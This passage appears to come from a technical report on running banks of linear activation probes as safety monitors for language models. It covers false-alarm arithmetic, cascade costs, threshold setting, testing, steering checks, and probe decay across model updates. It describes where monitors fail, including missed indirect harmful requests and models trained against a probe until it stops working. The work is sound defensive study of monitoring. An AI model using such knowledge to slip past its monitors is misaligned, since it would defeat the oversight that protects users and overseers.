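A hundred probes cost hardly more to run than four, but they raise far more false alarms. Suppose each of K probes flags a share α of harmless conversations, and the probes make their mistakes independently. A harmless conversation escapes all of them with probability (1 − α)^K, so the share that at least one probe flags is

1 − (1 − α)^K

| False positive rate of each probe | 1 probe | 10 probes | 100 probes | 1,000 probes |
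|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The combined false-alarm rate depends on how much the probes' mistakes overlap. It can be as low as the highest individual rate, if the probe with that rate also flags every harmless conversation the others flag, or as high as the sum of the individual rates, if no two probes flag the same harmless conversation. For a hundred probes at 0.1% each, the combined rate is therefore between 0.1% and 10%. If their mistakes were independent, it would be 9.5%, close to the upper limit.

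Correlation between the scores has to be strong to lower the combined false alarm rate much. If the hundred scores are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the combined rate is about 4.5%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.8%.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the overlap between seven monitors for harmful requests, three of which read activations. Each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. Two monitors would together flag 1.99% if their false alarms were independent, and the actual pairs flagged 1.5–1.9%. Because all seven were built to detect harmful requests, probes for unrelated concepts such as taxation and flattery will probably overlap even less. A company can therefore plan for a total false alarm rate close to what independent probes would produce.

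### What the second stage costs

A cascade's cost per conversation is the cost of its first stage plus the cost of its second stage multiplied by the share of conversations flagged, so the probes' combined false alarms directly increase the cost. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, each probe flags 1% of harmless ones, and the second stage is GPT-6.1 Sol, at the $0.0045 per conversation calculated earlier.

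| Concepts | Harmless traffic passed on | Probes, per year | Second stage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $0.03 | $16,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | $0.25 | $157,000 |
| 100 | 63% | $2.50 | $1.04 million |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | $25 | $1.64 million |

With a hundred concepts, the cascade saves only slightly more than a third of the compute needed to send everything to the second stage. In the earlier weapons cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built from two fine-tuned classifiers, the first classifier used about 77% of the total compute. When linear probes are the first stage, the second stage uses nearly all of the compute, so reducing false alarms matters much more than making the probes faster.

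The table's figures are based on the second stage reading each flagged conversation once. A hundred probes, each with a 1% false alarm rate, raise an average of one false alarm per harmless conversation, and a thousand raise ten. If the company ran a separate check for every alarm, a thousand concepts would require an average of ten readings per harmless conversation. To keep it to one reading, the company should put all the flagged concepts into a single prompt. Overlap between probes concentrates the alarms in fewer conversations but doesn't change the average number.

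Human reviewers can't replace the second stage at this volume. Even a hundred probes, each with a 0.1% false alarm rate, would send them 95,000 harmless conversations a day, which would cost $95,000 to review at a dollar each. More elaborate monitors also raise false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39–58% of the alarms from mainstream monitors of AI agents concerned safe runs. Those alarms came from research datasets. Unsafe runs are probably much rarer in live traffic, so the share of false alarms would be higher there.

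### Keeping the total down

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for every probe. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives two standard formulas for choosing it. The Šidák correction sets the false-alarm rate for each of K independent detectors at 1 − (1 − A)^(1/K), where A is the combined rate the company will accept. The Bonferroni correction, A/K, keeps the combined rate at or below A even if the detectors are correlated. For a combined rate of 1% and a hundred probes, both give about 0.01% per probe.

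Stricter thresholds miss more real cases. Suppose harmful conversations score four standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The AUROC is then 0.998, close to perfect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe catches 95% of harmful conversations. It catches 82% at a rate of 0.1% and only 61% at a rate of 0.01%.

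The company can also make one decision from all the scores together. It converts each score to a percentile among harmless conversations, takes the most extreme percentile for each conversation, and sets a single cutoff that 1% of harmless traffic exceeds. This automatically accounts for correlation between scores. With a hundred probes and a correlation of 0.5, each probe could have a false positive rate of 0.017% instead of 0.010%, a modest gain.

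A small classifier trained on all the scores could learn from their combinations, for example that a high score for threats is usually harmless when the score for fiction is also high. But the classifier needs its own labelled conversations, and whenever the company adds a concept, it has to refit and retest the classifier.

Adding a second detector for the same concept doesn't necessarily help. Karne tested pairs of monitors, limiting each pair to a combined false positive rate of 1%. No pair beat the best single monitor when an alarm from either monitor counted as an alarm for the pair. When Karne averaged the two monitors' rankings instead, only one of 21 pairs beat it.

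A company can also require two detectors to agree, as the rule for tax scams does. Karne's figures imply that his pairs both flagged 0.1–0.5% of the harmless prompts, at least ten times the 0.01% expected from two independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that requiring agreement on a toy grammar problem removed every false alarm without missing any true cases. However, one of the two detectors was a sentence parser that never raised a false alarm itself.

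Finally, the company can rank its concepts by harm and give the most harmful ones a larger share of the permitted false alarms. With a limit of 1%, it could allow 0.1% for each of the five most harmful concepts and 0.005% for each of the other 95, which adds up to 0.975%. For probes like the one in the example above, the share of cases caught rises from 61% to 82% for the top five concepts and falls to 54% for the rest. The company could also check the less harmful concepts on only a sample of traffic.

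### How many examples a test needs

A false positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to verify. If a probe's true rate is p, it raises no false alarm on n independent harmless examples with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the company sees no false alarms in 300 examples, it can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 examples with no false alarms, and confirming a rate below 0.01% takes 30,000. If one false alarm turns up, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000.

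One set of harmless texts can test every probe. Running 30,000 texts of 500 tokens through the example model with 70 billion parameters takes about an hour and a half and costs about $4, whether the bank holds one probe or a thousand. People need to check only the texts that a probe flags, so the set doesn't have to be labeled first. If each probe flags 0.01% of the texts, or about three, checking the alarms from a thousand probes costs about $3,000 at a dollar per check.

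Testing a thousand probes at once requires more texts, because some probes can pass by luck. If every probe had a true false-alarm rate of exactly 0.01%, about 50 of them would still raise no false alarms in 30,000 texts. To be 95% confident about all thousand together, the company has to replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/1,000, which raises the number of texts needed to about 99,000.

These bounds apply only to traffic that resembles the test set. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of prompts from one public collection of chatbot conversations, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0–3.6% of prompts from another. The company should therefore draw its harmless texts from its own users. It should also use separate texts for setting thresholds and for testing.

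Positive examples can't be shared this way. If a probe catches 90 of 100 tax scams, its true rate probably lies between 83% and 95%, and narrowing that range requires testing on more scams. Each concept also needs near misses, which are harmless texts that resemble it. With 100 of each at a dollar per check, testing costs $200 per concept, or $200,000 for a thousand concepts. That is far more than the shared part of the test costs.

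A probe with a low false positive rate on ordinary traffic can still flag many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes that Tsatsos trained to detect harmful requests flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of such prompts. At thresholds where the probes caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, they caught only 19–34% of those in another.

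The positives in a monitor's test set should also include harmful requests that the model actually answers, because catching a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents little harm. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing what it asked for. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. On the indirect versions, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 21% of the requests that the model answered, compared with 67% of those that the model refused.

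Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack detector on four test sets for false alarms and five for missed attacks. They would have overlooked the failures described earlier without the sets of long inputs. Detectors are less accurate than these tests show when people deliberately try to evade them.

Monitors still need testing after launch because users change what they write about. Leong tested a method for detecting such changes without labels. It compares the latest scores with an earlier sample and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. It detected 87% of the changes he constructed, after an average of 40 inputs when it compared 100 scores at a time. On more varied traffic, its false alarms increased more than fivefold unless he recalibrated it. The changes mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method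 detects a gradual loss of accuracy.

### Checking what a probe detects

A probe can pass all these tests by detecting something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Several checks can reveal this, and each tests something different.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing a probe with another probe trained on arbitrary labels. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same in training and testing, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising words. Suppose the company generated its threats and harmless texts from 20 scenarios. It can give each scenario an arbitrary label and train a second probe to predict those labels. If the second probe is almost as accurate as the first, the first may only have learned to recognise scenarios. The company can check by testing the first probe on scenarios that were absent from training.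 Tsatsos did this by holding out a whole type of harmless prompt, such as questions about killing a computer process, together with the harmful prompts that use the same words.

Near misses test whether a monitor is reacting to something that often accompanies a concept, such as alarming vocabulary or a business tone, rather than to the concept itself. They are the most useful check for a monitor because they measure the mistakes it will make in use. But adding them to the training set can make the monitor miss more real cases. Karne fine-tuned the safety classifier Qwen3Guard on harmful requests and ordinary prompts, which raised the share of answered, indirect harmful requests it caught from 24% to 42%. When he added harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share fell to 4%, apparently because the classifier had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harmlessness. Training on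 harmful and harmless requests written in the same three ways raised the share to 89%. A probe might react differently, but the company should still check that adding near misses hasn't made its probe miss real cases.

A third check removes the direction from the model's activations while the model writes. For a direction v of length one, the formula is

x′ = x − (x·v)v

If x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2, and subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. If the model stops making threats after this change but still writes normally, its threats depended on that direction. If nothing changes, the model may be using other directions, and the probe can still detect threats well. The company can also remove the direction for a feature that may occur alongside threats, such as text length, and test whether the threat probe still works.

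Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. If the model then writes more threats, the direction can influence its behaviour. Karne used steering to find out what Qwen3Guard responds to. He calculated the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions of the same requests, then added it to the activations for indirect requests. The classifier flagged 100% of them, up from 26%, although the text was the same. Adding the difference calculated from harmless requests had nearly the same effect, so the classifier was evidently treating bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

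A monitor needs neither intervention, only a score that keeps tracking the concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions ranging gradually from a trained probe to the difference in means. The direction that steered best lay closer to the difference in means than the one that detected best. The company needs causal evidence if it wants to use the same direction to change the model's behaviour. For monitoring, spending the money on more varied near misses is usually better.

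### Recomputing probes for a new model

A probe's direction is specific to one version of one model. When the company replaces the model, it has to recompute every probe, set new thresholds and repeat the tests. It can reuse the example texts, as Rozenfeld and colleagues point out for their 23 elements.

The computing for a thousand concepts would cost about $28 at $3 an hour. With 200 texts of 200 tokens each, the concepts come to 40 million tokens. Processing these on a model with 70 billion parameters takes 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about four hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Test texts for each concept might take another four hours, and the shared harmless set an hour and a half.

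Labels that describe a text, such as whether it contains a threat, also carry over to the updated model. But if the concept concerns the model's own behaviour, such as inventing a citation or cheating on a task, the new model will behave differently on the same prompts. The company then has to generate and label new replies, which could cost far more than $28.

A separate classifier that reads text avoids most of this work because it doesn't use the model's activations. The company should still test it on a sample of the new model's replies, since their style may have changed.

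### How quickly old probes fail

Some updates change a model so little that the old probes keep working. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four concepts on two models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes again. The updates were mainly quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which Duan either kept separate, merged into the weights, or trained on a quantised model.

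| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The results also depended on the concept. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a set that contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound similar. Even when AUROC changed little, probes could miss many more cases at a low false positive rate. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

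Duan's and Tsatsos's results seem to conflict, but they largely agree where the studies overlap. Tsatsos found that probes kept nearly all their accuracy on successors of the same base model, and his main test used XSTest, the same collection of prompts Duan used for the most stable concept. Probes for other concepts may lose much more accuracy when the model is updated.

Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned in the new models, and found angles of 17–35 degrees. If nothing else had changed and both classes were spread equally in all directions, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between them, where θ is the angle of the turn. At 30 degrees, that is 87%. On the successors trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, the old probes kept 88–98%, more than this formula gives for their angles. Part of the turn may have been at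 right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score. The angle was therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, so the company has to test the probe directly.

Which tokens a probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests probes for a text's authorship before and after the model is trained further. Probes that read the text's tokens lost very little, while those that read the last position before the answer transferred only partly. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, which may help explain why so many failed.

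In most of the cases Duan examined, the update had moved the information without destroying it. Retraining a probe on the new activations typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. He also repaired probes without labels by running the same texts through both models and fitting a matrix that maps new activations to old ones. The old probe then scores the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 failing cases he tried, although he counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

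One such matrix, A, works for a whole bank of probes. If W holds the weights of a thousand probes, the company can compute WA once and use it as the new bank. Recomputing the probes from the example texts takes so little compute that this method is mainly useful when the company no longer has those texts, perhaps because it had to delete users' conversations.

Training a model against its own monitor causes a more serious problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to lower a probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations shifted until it no longer worked. Probes refitted repeatedly during training changed direction by as much as 90 degrees. A company that uses a probe's score in training therefore can't rely on the original probe afterwards.

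### Moving probes to an unrelated model

If the company switches to a model from another developer, the old probe's weights are useless. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tests moving ordinary probes between two models whose activations have the same number of entries, and the probes do no better than guessing. The study instead describes each text by the angles between its activations and those of 300–600 fixed reference texts. This gives each text one coordinate per reference text in any model, and a probe trained on one model's coordinates can run on another's without new labels.

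Transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the original AUROC's advantage over guessing. On one set of prompts, a probe trained on the same model detected unsafe replies with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for a transferred probe. But a transferred probe for predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct did barely better than guessing on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.52. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.79.

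An earlier study, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), moved probes between two small models of the same family. The transferred probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on those about programming code and human languages, where retraining restored the accuracy. A transferred probe can therefore give a company some protection as soon as it switches models, while it runs the stored texts through the new model and tests the replacement probes.
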